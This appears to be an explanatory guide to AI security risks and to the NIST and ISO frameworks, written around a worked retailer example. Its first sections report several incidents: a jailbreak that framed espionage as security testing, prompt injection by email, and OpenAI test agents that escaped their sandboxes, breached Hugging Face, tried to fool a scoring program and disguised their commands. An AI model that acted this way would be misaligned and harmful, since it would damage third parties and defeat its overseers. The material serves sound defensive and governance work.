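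An attacker who hijacks the organisation's own AI, for example through prompt injection, can use the access the organisation has already granted it. The EchoLeak researchers needed only to send an email. Copilot was authorised to read the employee's files, so better passwords would not have stopped them. To defend against this, the architect needs to keep outsiders' text away from sensitive data and powerful tools, and to require a person's approval for actions that are hard to reverse.

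An agent may also go beyond its task without an attacker. Suppose the retailer's chatbot cannot open an order record, finds an administrator's password in a log and uses it. As in the Air Canada case, a filter for malicious input would have nothing to block. The controls that help are least privilege (giving the agent only the access its task requires), monitoring that the agent cannot alter, and a reliable way to stop it. The agent also needs an acceptable way to report that it could not finish.

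The US agencies NIST, the NSA and CISA adopted a similar distinction in the incident practices they published in October 2026. According to the National Law Review, a cybersecurity incident targets a system of any kind or its information, while an "SI control incident" originates from an AI system (SI, for super intelligence, is the agencies' new term for AI). A control incident requires a significant action that neither the operator nor an adversary directed. The agencies therefore treat an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, even though the organisation never wanted it.

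The same event can pose a different security problem for each organisation involved. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's problem was that its own agents had exceeded their task, while Hugging Face needed defences against an outside attack by AI.

### Attackers who use AI

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage. The attackers got past the model's safety training by presenting the work as legitimate security testing, then used the model to attack the networks of about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points.

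Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 by monitoring its service. It then banned the accounts and notified the organisations affected. Its estimate of the AI's share of the work comes from its own investigation. It also found that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

A year later, attackers no longer depended on one company's coding agent. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (October 2026) describes how a group called Storm-0940 used ARTEX, a framework that directs AI agents through the stages of an attack, against hundreds of organisations. In some cases, the group gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing the target. People still chose the targets and oversaw the operation, and none of the techniques was new. The Centre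 thinks skilled defenders can detect most of this activity, but expects it to become less visible.

ARTEX is open-source software that anyone can download. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*, its author released it in July 2026, and by late November the security company Infrawatch had counted more than 130 variants. By then, Microsoft had linked ARTEX to several Chinese and North Korean state groups.

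Governments have been among the victims. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) reports that on 19 November the European Commission confirmed that an AI-driven campaign had forced it to shut down several applications temporarily. Canada's foreign ministry learned on 25 November of a breach in its export permit system, restored the service three days later and disclosed the breach on 30 November. Canadian officials believe that the people behind the wider activity in government networks used AI tools, but have not published evidence of how much of the work the AI did.

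### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in sandboxes, which are environments meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. The test's designers had accidentally made some of the tasks impossible to solve as set.

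The agents communicated through the shared package server and used a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet, where they found Hugging Face users' exposed access keys. Between 11 and 13 July, they used such keys and further flaws to get into Hugging Face's live systems. They ran code on 41 of its data-processing servers, copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control over one group of machines. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

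Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents on the message board, over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents in the attack. OpenAI says its agents were looking for solutions to the test, but the researchers think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it.

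Some agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it lay outside their task, so an instruction to stay within scope would have been a weak control on its own. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents also disguised some of the commands they ran, so investigators could not rely on the transcripts alone. The research was also limited because OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, and because the volume of data forced the researchers to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

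OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents sooner. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. After the agents' activity brought down the package server on 4 July, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator access to it. They removed the shared password and blocked the known flaws. Testing resumed on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for incident response understood the significance of the message board.

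Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about activity in OpenAI's systems led its staff to find access keys that matched the ones Hugging Face had reported stolen. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July, and its technical report and the outside researchers' report followed on 26 August.

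### Do laboratory incidents carry over to ordinary companies?

Conditions in the OpenAI test differed from those in most companies. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, asked them to exploit software, and ran them without the safeguards in its products. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. An automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses in its products would also have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

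OpenAI measured the factor of 100 itself. If an agent breaks through a boundary in 1% of runs without safeguards, a hundredfold reduction lowers that to one run in 10,000. A company that runs 50,000 such tasks a month should still expect about five failures a month.

An earlier incident also suggests that attempts like this are not limited to hacking tests. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. It tried to break through the package server to get them. The attempt failed, and the agent lacked the safeguards of a finished product. But the task was ordinary office work, and broken links, expired permissions or missing files can make such tasks impossible in any company.

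*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes an AISI cyber test in which agents took sustained action against real people, beyond what their task required. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work after tightening that access and adding live monitoring.

The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to establish which models were involved, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active. The answers can considerably reduce concern about an organisation's own agents, because a commercial product normally has safeguards that the test lacked. They are less reassuring about outside attackers, who can choose a downloadable model and remove its safeguards. OpenAI tells companies to treat attacks by coordinated agents as a credible near-term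 threat and recommends using more AI for defence. OpenAI sells AI for this purpose, but the ARTEX attacks independently support its warning.

A company can test how its own agent reacts to an impossible task. The retailer, for example, could disconnect the refund tool in a test copy of its system, leave an unused administrator password where the chatbot can read it, and see whether the chatbot reports the fault or tries the password.

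## What do the NIST frameworks ask an organisation to do?

NIST does not regulate companies, so a private organisation can follow its guidance on AI, adapt it or ignore it. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) and the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) set out broad outcomes, such as knowing which AI systems the organisation has. Profiles are more specific, and control overlays deal with individual measures, such as limiting which accounts can read a set of training data. By December 2026 both frameworks were final, although NIST had begun to revise the AI RMF. Much of the detailed guidance on AI security still existed only as drafts or outlines.

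### The AI Risk Management Framework

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to write the *AI Risk Management Framework*. According to the framework, the work took 18 months and drew on more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government. NIST intended the framework for every sector and every use of AI. It covers harm to individuals and society as well as to the organisation, so security is only one of its subjects.

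The NIST AI Risk Management Framework has four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and staff training across the whole organisation. The other three apply to one AI system at a time. Under Map, the organisation describes what the system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm, in enough detail to decide whether to go ahead. Under Measure, it tests for the risks it has found and records any it cannot measure. Under Manage, it ranks those risks, chooses whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one, and prepares for incidents.

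NIST splits the functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, most of them a single sentence long. The table paraphrases one subcategory from each function and lists something the retailer could produce to meet it.

| Function | Subcategory | What the retailer could produce |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | 1.6: keep an inventory of AI systems, with resources that match the organisation's risk priorities | A register listing the chatbot, its owner, its model and its tools |
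| Map | 3.5: define, assess and document how people oversee the system | A rule on which refunds staff must approve, and a check that they have time to read them |
| Measure | 2.7: evaluate and document the system's security and resilience | A record of attack tests |
| Manage | 2.4: be able to override or switch off a system that departs from its intended use | A named person on call, an off switch that staff have tried, and a way to pay refunds by hand |

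NIST words a subcategory as a state that the organisation has already reached. Under Measure 2.7, security and resilience "are evaluated and documented". The wording doesn't specify who evaluates them, by what method or what result is good enough, so the retailer has to decide. Its test record might give the versions of the model and system prompt, the attacks tried, the number of attempts, the attack success rate and the name of the person who accepted the result. It should also list the changes that require a new test. The trial with a broken refund tool and an unused administrator password would belong in this record.

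A companion document, the AI RMF Playbook, suggests actions for each subcategory. NIST tells organisations to use as many or as few of these as apply to them, and nobody issues a certificate for doing so.

The framework also describes a trustworthy AI system by seven characteristics: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. These can conflict. If the retailer's fraud detector explains every refusal, honest customers can correct mistakes, but fraudsters also learn what to change next time. A stricter detector may turn away more genuine customers, perhaps more from some groups than others. NIST leaves such trade-offs to the organisation. The architect is mainly responsible for security and resilience, but needs to tell the system's owner when a control weakens one of the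 other characteristics.

The *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) now carries a notice that NIST is revising it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these topics relates to system security, so an organisation has little reason to postpone work on Measure 2.7, although NIST has not announced what else it will change.

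In June 2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page stated that NIST was revising version 1.0. The only release it listed for April was a concept note on critical infrastructure, so it did not support a commercial blog's claim that NIST had published a draft of AI RMF 2.0 that month.

### Twelve risks of generative AI

The Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile (AI 600-1), which NIST released on 26 July 2024, adapts the AI RMF to generative AI. It lists twelve risks that this technology creates or makes worse.

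| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that the model presents with confidence |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats and advice on self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks of personal data, or correct guesses about people |
| Environmental impacts | The energy and other resources that models consume |
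| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Worse results for some groups, or outputs that become too alike |
| Human-AI configuration | People who trust the system too much, too little or as if it were a person |
| Information integrity | False or misleading content that spreads widely |
| Information security | Attacks on the system, and AI help for attacks on others |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works or exposure of trade secrets |
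| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual abuse imagery and intimate images made without consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Data, models or software from suppliers that nobody has checked properly |

An architect will spend the most time on information security, data privacy and the value chain, but the other risks also affect the design. Air Canada's loss came from confabulation, and the approval step for the retailer's refunds fails if staff trust the chatbot too much and approve everything.

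The profile attaches about 200 suggested actions to the framework's subcategories. For example, under Measure 2.7 NIST suggests red-teaming against prompt injection, data poisoning and model extraction. The retailer can start from this list of attacks, but the profile doesn't specify how many attempts to make or what score counts as a pass.

The profile's treatment of agents is dated. None of its twelve risks covers an agent that goes beyond its task when no attacker is involved, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face two years after NIST published the list. An organisation that builds its risk register from the profile should add this risk.

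### Critical infrastructure

The April 2026 concept note announces an AI RMF profile for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, explain that the profile will cover operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes, as well as office computers. It should also help operators state their requirements in terms that developers and suppliers can act on.

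Operators need some properties that a language model cannot offer by itself. Sheh and Stanley list deterministic behaviour (the same input always gives the same result), fail-safe operation and graceful degradation (a failing system loses functions step by step instead of all at once). Their examples include a plant-monitoring system that watches for conditions outside the range in which engineers have verified it, and robots with conventional, deterministic fail-safe controllers. These controllers limit what the AI can do, much as a refund cap in the payment system limits the retailer's chatbot.

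The note sets no requirements. NIST used it to ask for use cases, points of confusion, and existing policies that operators find hard to apply to AI.

### The Cybersecurity Framework and its AI profile

The CSF covers cybersecurity in general, and many organisations used it before they had any AI. Version 2.0, released in February 2024, has six functions. Govern covers strategy, roles and oversight. Identify covers what the organisation owns and what threatens it, and Protect covers safeguards such as access limits. Detect, Respond and Recover cover noticing an attack, containing it and restoring normal service. Both frameworks have a Govern function, but in the CSF it concerns only cybersecurity risk.

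An organisation using the CSF describes which outcomes it achieves now (its current profile) and which it wants to achieve (its target profile), then plans how to close the gap. Vance (2026), in *NIST Releases Draft Guide for AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Framework Analysis*, reports that NIST has drafted a guide to doing this with generative AI, which includes prompts and the files of a fictional company. Anyone who tries the method on real files should choose the AI service carefully, because an attacker could learn from a current profile where the organisation is weak.

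The Cyber AI Profile, numbered IR 8596, applies the CSF to AI. It is a community profile, which NIST writes for many organisations to share, whereas each organisation writes its own current and target profiles. Megas and colleagues published the preliminary draft in December 2025 and divided it into three focus areas:

- Secure covers the protection of the organisation's own AI systems, including their data, infrastructure and suppliers.
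- Defend covers the use of AI in the organisation's cyber defence, and the difficulties that this brings.
- Thwart covers resilience against attackers who use AI.

The areas overlap less in practice than you might expect from their names. For example, a company with no AI systems can skip Secure and Defend but still needs Thwart.

The draft has six tables, one for each CSF function, which fill about 70 pages, including about 20 for Govern. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* explains that the tables give AI-specific considerations for each focus area and a proposed priority from 1 to 3, with 1 for the outcomes to address first. Megas and colleagues asked reviewers how AI-specific considerations should affect these priorities.

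Some of the draft's advice concerns people rather than technology. For example, according to the law firm Goodwin Procter's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026), the draft's advice under Govern for the Secure area is to make sure that the relevant teams know which business outcomes rely on AI and can assess its decisions and respond to its errors. The retailer would need someone in customer service who can recognise a wrong refund, as well as someone in IT who can switch off the tool.

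PR.AA-05, a subcategory under Protect, calls for a policy on access permissions that the organisation enforces and reviews. The policy should follow least privilege and separation of duties, so that, for instance, nobody can both request and approve a payment. The way to meet this outcome changes between the areas. The retailer could take the following measures, which are illustrations and not NIST's text.

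| Focus area | Whose access matters | A measure for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | The chatbot's | It can read only the current customer's orders, and a separate service approves large refunds |
| Defend | That of an AI tool that sorts security alerts | It can disconnect a laptop from the network, but cannot delete accounts or edit its own logs |
| Thwart | Everyone's | The retailer removes unused permissions and shortens the life of access keys, because an attacker's agents can try stolen keys on many systems quickly |

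The three measures belong to different teams. A retailer that gives the whole subcategory to its AI team would probably miss the third measure, which protects the retailer even if it never launches the chatbot.

Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* notes that the draft does not define "AI" narrowly, so it covers recommendation engines and fraud scores as well as language models. This helps prevent gaps, but it means an organisation has to decide early which of its many pieces of software that use AI deserve the effort.

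### What a control overlay changes

Under the CSF, the retailer should limit access, but the framework does not describe the control in detail. NIST provides that detail in its SP 800-53 catalogue, which US federal agencies must use and other organisations can use too. The catalogue covers all kinds of computer systems, so a security team has to work out what each entry means for a model or a training pipeline (the software that prepares data and trains a model on it).

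An overlay does some of this work in advance. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, its writers can select controls from the catalogue, change their wording to deal with a particular risk, add guidance on how to apply them, and fill in values that the catalogue leaves blank, such as how often to scan for weaknesses. NIST plans overlays for five uses:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant based on a language model;
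- using and fine-tuning predictive AI;
- using a single AI agent;
- using several agents that work together;
- developing AI.

NIST (2026) set out the first overlay, for predictive AI, in an annotated outline for a workshop that January. The outline starts from two examples of a company using predictive AI, one to predict when its machines will fail and the other to score job applicants' CVs.

For control AC-06, least privilege, for example, the overlay's outline leaves the catalogue's requirement unchanged but expands the accompanying discussion so that the rule also covers models, pipelines and AI agents. It says organisations should consider giving separate identities to the training pipeline, the service that runs the model and the software that monitors it, and should restrict each service account to particular datasets, model files and computing resources. The outline also gives reference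 numbers for the related attacks in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues.

Suppose the retailer retrains its fraud detector every month. Under the expanded control, the account that runs the training could read last year's transactions but could not replace the live detector. A second account would deploy the new version after someone had checked it. An attacker who stole the first account could still poison the training data it handles, but could not deploy a tampered model directly.

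NIST assumes that organisations using the overlay already have a cybersecurity programme and the controls it recommends for moderate-impact systems, whose failure would do serious but not catastrophic damage. The overlay adds to these controls, so a small company that starts with it would find guidance on separating its pipeline accounts but might still lack the basic login and backup measures that guidance depends on. NIST has asked for comments on this assumption and may change it.

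For one control in the CV example, SI-03(08), the outline recommends checking incoming data for system commands, much as software identifies SQL injection. That makes sense for a conventional scoring model, where the danger is that the surrounding software runs the command. But if a company scores its CVs with a language model, the check would miss the hidden line in David C's example, because that line is not a system command. The architect should therefore choose an overlay by the type of model rather than the business task. NIST allows organisations to combine overlays, and here the company would need the generative one too.

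That overlay does not exist yet. NIST first aimed to publish a draft for one use in early fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. The January outline moved the target for predictive AI to April to June 2026. On 2 December 2026, that outline was still the newest text on NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* page. NIST plans to publish the generative overlay second, the one for developers third and a joint volume on single and multiple agents last, so companies that deploy agents now will have to write their own version of that guidance.

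### Secure development and AI agents

The Secure Software Development Framework is NIST's set of practices for writing software with fewer exploitable flaws. SP 800-218A, which NIST finished in July 2024, adapts it to generative AI and to "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could also help someone do serious harm. It is for organisations that build or buy AI models or the software around them. Its additions include checking the integrity of training and fine-tuning data before use and protecting model weights from theft and tampering.

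NIST's overlay for developers is meant to connect these practices to SP 800-53 controls, so that a company can manage them through its existing process. The overlay will also draw on AI 800-1, draft guidance for developers on limiting the misuse of powerful models. If the retailer fine-tunes its chatbot, SP 800-218A applies to the retailer directly. If it buys a finished service, it can use the practices to question the supplier, for example about who can alter the model's weights and how anyone would notice a change.

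NIST's centre for AI standards launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent security and identity. Companies can contribute to it, but it sets no requirements for them. A more specific project, on agent identity at NIST's cybersecurity centre, published ten design principles in Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST says that existing standards and technology do not yet fully meet all ten.

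### The change from "AI" to "SI"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026) gives its number as 14434. The order directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in their official communications, websites and policy documents.

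The new term refers to the same technology as the old one. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order's definition, under which SI means whatever the existing US statute defines as artificial intelligence. Elsewhere, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in every field. A federal agency would therefore classify a machine-learning spam filter as SI, but an AI researcher would not normally call it superintelligence.

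MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that agencies do not have to revise earlier regulations, contracts, grants or other historical documents. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* notes that existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now, but organisations' governance programmes have a terminology problem to solve.

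NIST has applied the order unevenly. On 20 October it renamed its overlay project from COSAiS (Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems) to COSIS (Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems), but the January outline keeps its old title. The web page for the Cyber AI Profile now calls it the Cyber SI Profile, but the draft keeps the old name. NIST (2026) lists an "SI Standards Team" whose email address begins with "ai-standards", and still refers to the "NIST AI RMF". MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST's centre for AI standards has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It also reports plans to update SP 800-61, NIST's guide to incident response.

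A team tracking NIST's work should search for both terms and record documents by number, since IR 8596 is the same document under either name. It should also remember that "SI" in SP 800-53 has long meant the system and information integrity family of controls. Control SI-04, for example, is about monitoring systems of every kind, not super intelligence.

### What is final and what is a draft

| Document | Status | What NIST plans next |
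|---|---|---|
| AI RMF 1.0 | Final since January 2023, under revision | A revised version, with no date |
| Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) | Final since July 2024 | No new version announced on the AI RMF page |
| AI RMF profile for critical infrastructure | Concept note of April 2026 | A draft, after consultation |
| CSF 2.0 | Final since February 2024 | More guides and profiles |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Preliminary draft of December 2025 | An initial public draft |
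| Control overlays (IR 8605 and 8605A–D) | Outline of the method and the predictive AI overlay, January 2026 | Final versions in 2027, if resources allow |
| SP 800-218A | Final since July 2024 | Links to SP 800-53 through the developers' overlay |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | A programme of work since 2026, not a standard | Further guidance and research |

The Cyber AI Profile is still an early draft. NIST has yet to publish an initial public draft and collect comments on it, and must do both before it can finish the profile. In mid-November 2026, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page gave the status as "Reviewing Comments", ten months after the comment period closed and six months after a series of working sessions in April and May.

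A company can use the drafts for ideas now, but it should not promise a customer that it complies with one, because the subcategory or priority it relies on may change. A contract should give the version number and date of any framework it cites, since these matter more than the name.

### Outcomes without a method

An organisation can meet the wording of the AI RMF and still do very little. Suppose two companies test their chatbots against prompt injection, one with 20 attempts and the other with 3,000, and no attack succeeds. Both have evaluated and documented security, as required under Measure 2.7. But 20 failed attacks are weak evidence, as the earlier calculation showed. To be 95% confident that attacks succeed less than 1% of the time, a company needs about 300 independent attempts with no successes, and for 0.1% it needs about 3,000. The framework does not specify which success rate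 either company should test for.

Critics therefore object that NIST names outcomes without explaining how to reach them or how much is enough. Practitioners raised a version of this complaint with NIST. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) records that participants in January 2026 discussed more specific, risk-based guidance and aids such as worked use cases. They also discussed the need for consistent terms and whether the profile would stay stable. These last two concerns are hard to reconcile with a request for more detail, because detailed advice about a fast-changing technology goes out of date sooner.

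Defenders of the approach reply that the frameworks are deliberately general, and that profiles and overlays are meant to supply the detail. The outline for predictive AI supports them on method. The overlay's version of AC-06 specifies which accounts to separate, whereas the catalogue's version gives a general instruction to restrict access.

The overlay gives less guidance on how much is enough. Control RA-05 requires organisations to scan for vulnerabilities at a frequency that they define. The overlay specifies three occasions: when the system goes into service, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and "at organization-defined intervals based on risk assessment". The first two are useful instructions, but the third still leaves the organisation to decide how often to scan. Similarly, according to the discussion of control SA-15(01), companies should not deploy a model that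 misses their quality metrics, but they choose those metrics themselves.

Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* describes a voluntary framework for the financial sector. The US Treasury led the partnership that completed it in February 2026, and executives from more than 100 financial institutions took part. The framework keeps NIST's four functions and adds 230 controls beneath them, with examples of evidence that would show each control is in place. One control is to develop a policy on acceptable uses of AI, which an organisation either has or does not have. A questionnaire places each firm at a stage of AI adoption as a starting point, so a community bank need not begin where a multinational does. However, a firm's stage of adoption is only a rough guide to how much it could lose. A small bank with one agent that can make payments may face a greater risk than a large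 one with a hundred internal chatbots.

NIST reasonably leaves each organisation to set its own limit on acceptable risk, because no single attack success rate could suit both the retailer's chatbot and a hospital's system. A wrong answer from the chatbot might cost the price of a pair of shoes, while one from the hospital's system might kill a patient. NIST's general guides to risk assessment, SP 800-30 and IR 8286, help an organisation work out its limit.

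However, the open question carries a legal risk. The second Mondaq article on the Cyber AI Profile warns that regulators, federal agencies and people suing a company could treat the profile as a benchmark for reasonable security, although it is not binding. After an incident, a company might then have to defend its choices to people who already know the outcome. Those choices will be easier to defend if the company wrote down its limit beforehand. The retailer might decide, for example, to accept a refund attack that succeeds in fewer than 1% of attempts because a cap of $50 limits each loss. It might also decide to run at least 300 attempts before launch and repeat the test after every change of model.

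## What do the ISO standards require, and what does a certificate show?

NIST does not certify anyone, so a company that wants outside confirmation of how it manages AI can have an auditor check it against the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for an AI management system. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard in December 2023. They leave certification to other organisations, which work under national accreditation schemes.

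ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products or services involving AI. ISO's catalogue page, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), explains that the standard offers a way to manage AI risks across an organisation and does not look at the details of specific applications. In March 2026 the European standards body CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard without changes (ISO/IEC, *Information technology*). *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out that certification does not automatically mean compliance with the EU AI Act.

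### From scope to review

The standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), sets out its requirements in clauses 4 to 10. Clause 4, on scope, requires the organisation to work out its role towards each AI system, such as developer, provider or customer, and to decide whose expectations it has to meet. The organisation then writes down the boundaries of the management system. The retailer with the refund chatbot is a customer of the model's maker and a provider to its own shoppers, so it has duties in both roles.

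Clause 5 makes top management responsible for an AI policy, for resources and for assigning roles. Someone must have the authority to make sure that the management system meets the standard, and someone must report to top management on its performance. If the scope covers only part of a company, "top management" means the people who run that part, so a company can obtain a certificate for one division without involving its board.

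Clause 6 covers most of the risk work. The organisation sets criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The retailer's limit on successful refund attacks would be one of these criteria. The organisation then identifies its AI risks, estimates their consequences and likelihood, compares the results with the criteria and decides which risks to treat first. The method has to give consistent and comparable results when repeated. The standard requires the retailer to have a criterion but supplies no figure, so, like NIST, it leaves the retailer to choose the limit.

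The next step is risk treatment, in which the organisation chooses what to do about each risk, selects the controls and writes a plan. An authorised manager must approve the plan and accept the residual risks.

Clause 6 also requires an AI system impact assessment, which considers the effects on individuals, groups and society. It must cover foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. Suppose the retailer's chatbot often misunderstands customers who write poor English and refuses their refunds. This may cost the retailer very little, or even save it money, so an assessment of the retailer's own losses could miss the harm to customers. The organisation must take the results of the impact assessment into account in its risk assessment. In *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs*, Manimbo and Sigman (2026), who work for the American certification firm Schellman, expect companies to do the impact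 assessment first.

Clause 7 covers resources, competence and documents, and clause 8 covers operation. Under clause 8, the organisation carries out its plans and repeats the risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment while its AI systems are in use. NIST's table comparing the AI RMF with the final draft of 42001 matches these steps to ongoing monitoring and periodic review. If the retailer connects its chatbot to the loyalty-card database, it should repeat these steps.

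Clause 9 requires monitoring, internal audits and management reviews. In an internal audit, the organisation checks its own management system or pays an outsider to do so. Top management then reviews how the system is performing. Clause 10 covers nonconformities, ISO's term for requirements the organisation has not met. The organisation has to fix both the immediate problem and its cause. For example, an internal auditor might find that staff changed the chatbot's system prompt without repeating the attack tests. Running the missed tests would fix the immediate problem. To prevent a recurrence, the retailer could set its release software to reject any prompt without a test record.

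### Annex A and the Statement of Applicability

Annex A of the standard contains 38 controls under nine objectives, as Mohandas explains in a post for Women in CyberSecurity, a professional network. *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management System)*, an unsigned online summary, gives short names for the objectives. The right-hand column gives examples for the retailer, not text from the standard.

| Objective | What the retailer might show an auditor |
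|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | An AI policy that limits what a chatbot may decide alone |
| A.3 Internal organisation | A named owner for each AI system |
| A.4 Resources | A list of the models, data, tools and people each system depends on |
| A.5 Impact assessment | A study of customers whom the chatbot wrongly refuses |
| A.6 Life cycle | Test results and approval for each new version |
| A.7 Data | The source and quality checks of the data used for fine-tuning |
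| A.8 Information for interested parties | A notice that the customer is talking to an AI system |
| A.9 Use | Rules on what staff may use the chatbot for |
| A.10 Third parties | A contract that divides duties with the model's provider |

None of the nine objectives is specifically about security. Annex C lists security, along with safety, privacy and robustness, among the objectives an organisation might adopt. Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) also lists sources of risk in this annex, including the level of automation and problems with hardware. Annex C is informative, which in ISO's terms means it contains no requirements.

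The organisation does not have to use all 38 controls. It first works out which controls its risks call for, then compares them with Annex A to make sure it has not left out a necessary one. It records the result in a Statement of Applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion or exclusion. An entry for the retailer might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
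| Control | A.3.2, AI roles and responsibilities |
| Decision | Included |
| Justification | Risk 7 in the register: the chatbot pays wrong refunds at night and nobody on duty has the authority to stop it |
| How the retailer applies it | The head of customer service owns the chatbot. The engineer on call can switch off the refund tool without asking anyone. The finance director accepts the residual risk. |
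| Evidence | Signed role descriptions, the on-call rota, the record of the last switch-off drill and the finance director's written acceptance |

The standard does not prescribe this layout, and a company may keep its evidence in a separate file. But an auditor can test an entry this specific, for example by phoning the engineer on call and asking how to switch off the refund tool. An entry that read only "roles are defined in the AI policy" would show little more than that the retailer had a policy.

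Excluding a control is hard because, Manimbo and Sigman think, nearly all the controls apply to every organisation, though the extent depends on its role. For example, a retailer that buys a finished model cannot control how the supplier trained it, but the retailer can record which duties belong to the supplier and how it checks that the supplier meets them.

An organisation can also add its own controls or ones from other sources. The retailer could add the refund cap in its payment system and a test of at least 300 attack attempts before each release. Both would then be among the controls an auditor examines. An architect who wants the certificate to provide some evidence of security should therefore help write the statement rather than leave it to the compliance team.

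### What ISO/IEC 27001 adds

ISO/IEC 27001 is the standard for information security management systems. It predates 42001, and *LAAF* (2026), a preprint on accountability for applications of language models, describes the two as sharing a common template. Both use the same clause numbers and much of the same wording, and both require a Statement of Applicability. 27001 differs from 42001 in its subject, which is the protection of an organisation's information, and it has controls on matters such as access rights, logging, backups and the repair of software flaws.

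The retailer's chatbot needs both kinds of control. The ISO 42001 controls lead the retailer to ask who approves a new version and whether a customer can challenge a refusal. The ISO 27001 controls lead it to restrict who can edit the system prompt, protect the access key for the refund tool and keep an intruder from deleting the logs. With only the 42001 controls, the retailer could document the chatbot well but still leave its password where anyone in the office can read it.

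A company that holds one certificate has already done part of the work for the other.

| Part of the system | To add 42001 to 27001 | To add 27001 to 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Name the AI systems and the company's role towards each | Include the information to be protected, even where no AI uses it |
| Policy | Write an AI policy and set AI objectives | Write an information security policy and set security objectives |
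| Risk assessment | Add harm to individuals and society, and failures without an attacker | Add loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability across the whole scope |
| Impact assessment | Start one for the AI systems | No equivalent step |
| Controls | Compare with the 38 controls of 42001 and justify the choice | Compare with Annex A of 27001 and justify the choice |
| Internal audit and review | Extend them to AI | Extend them to information security |

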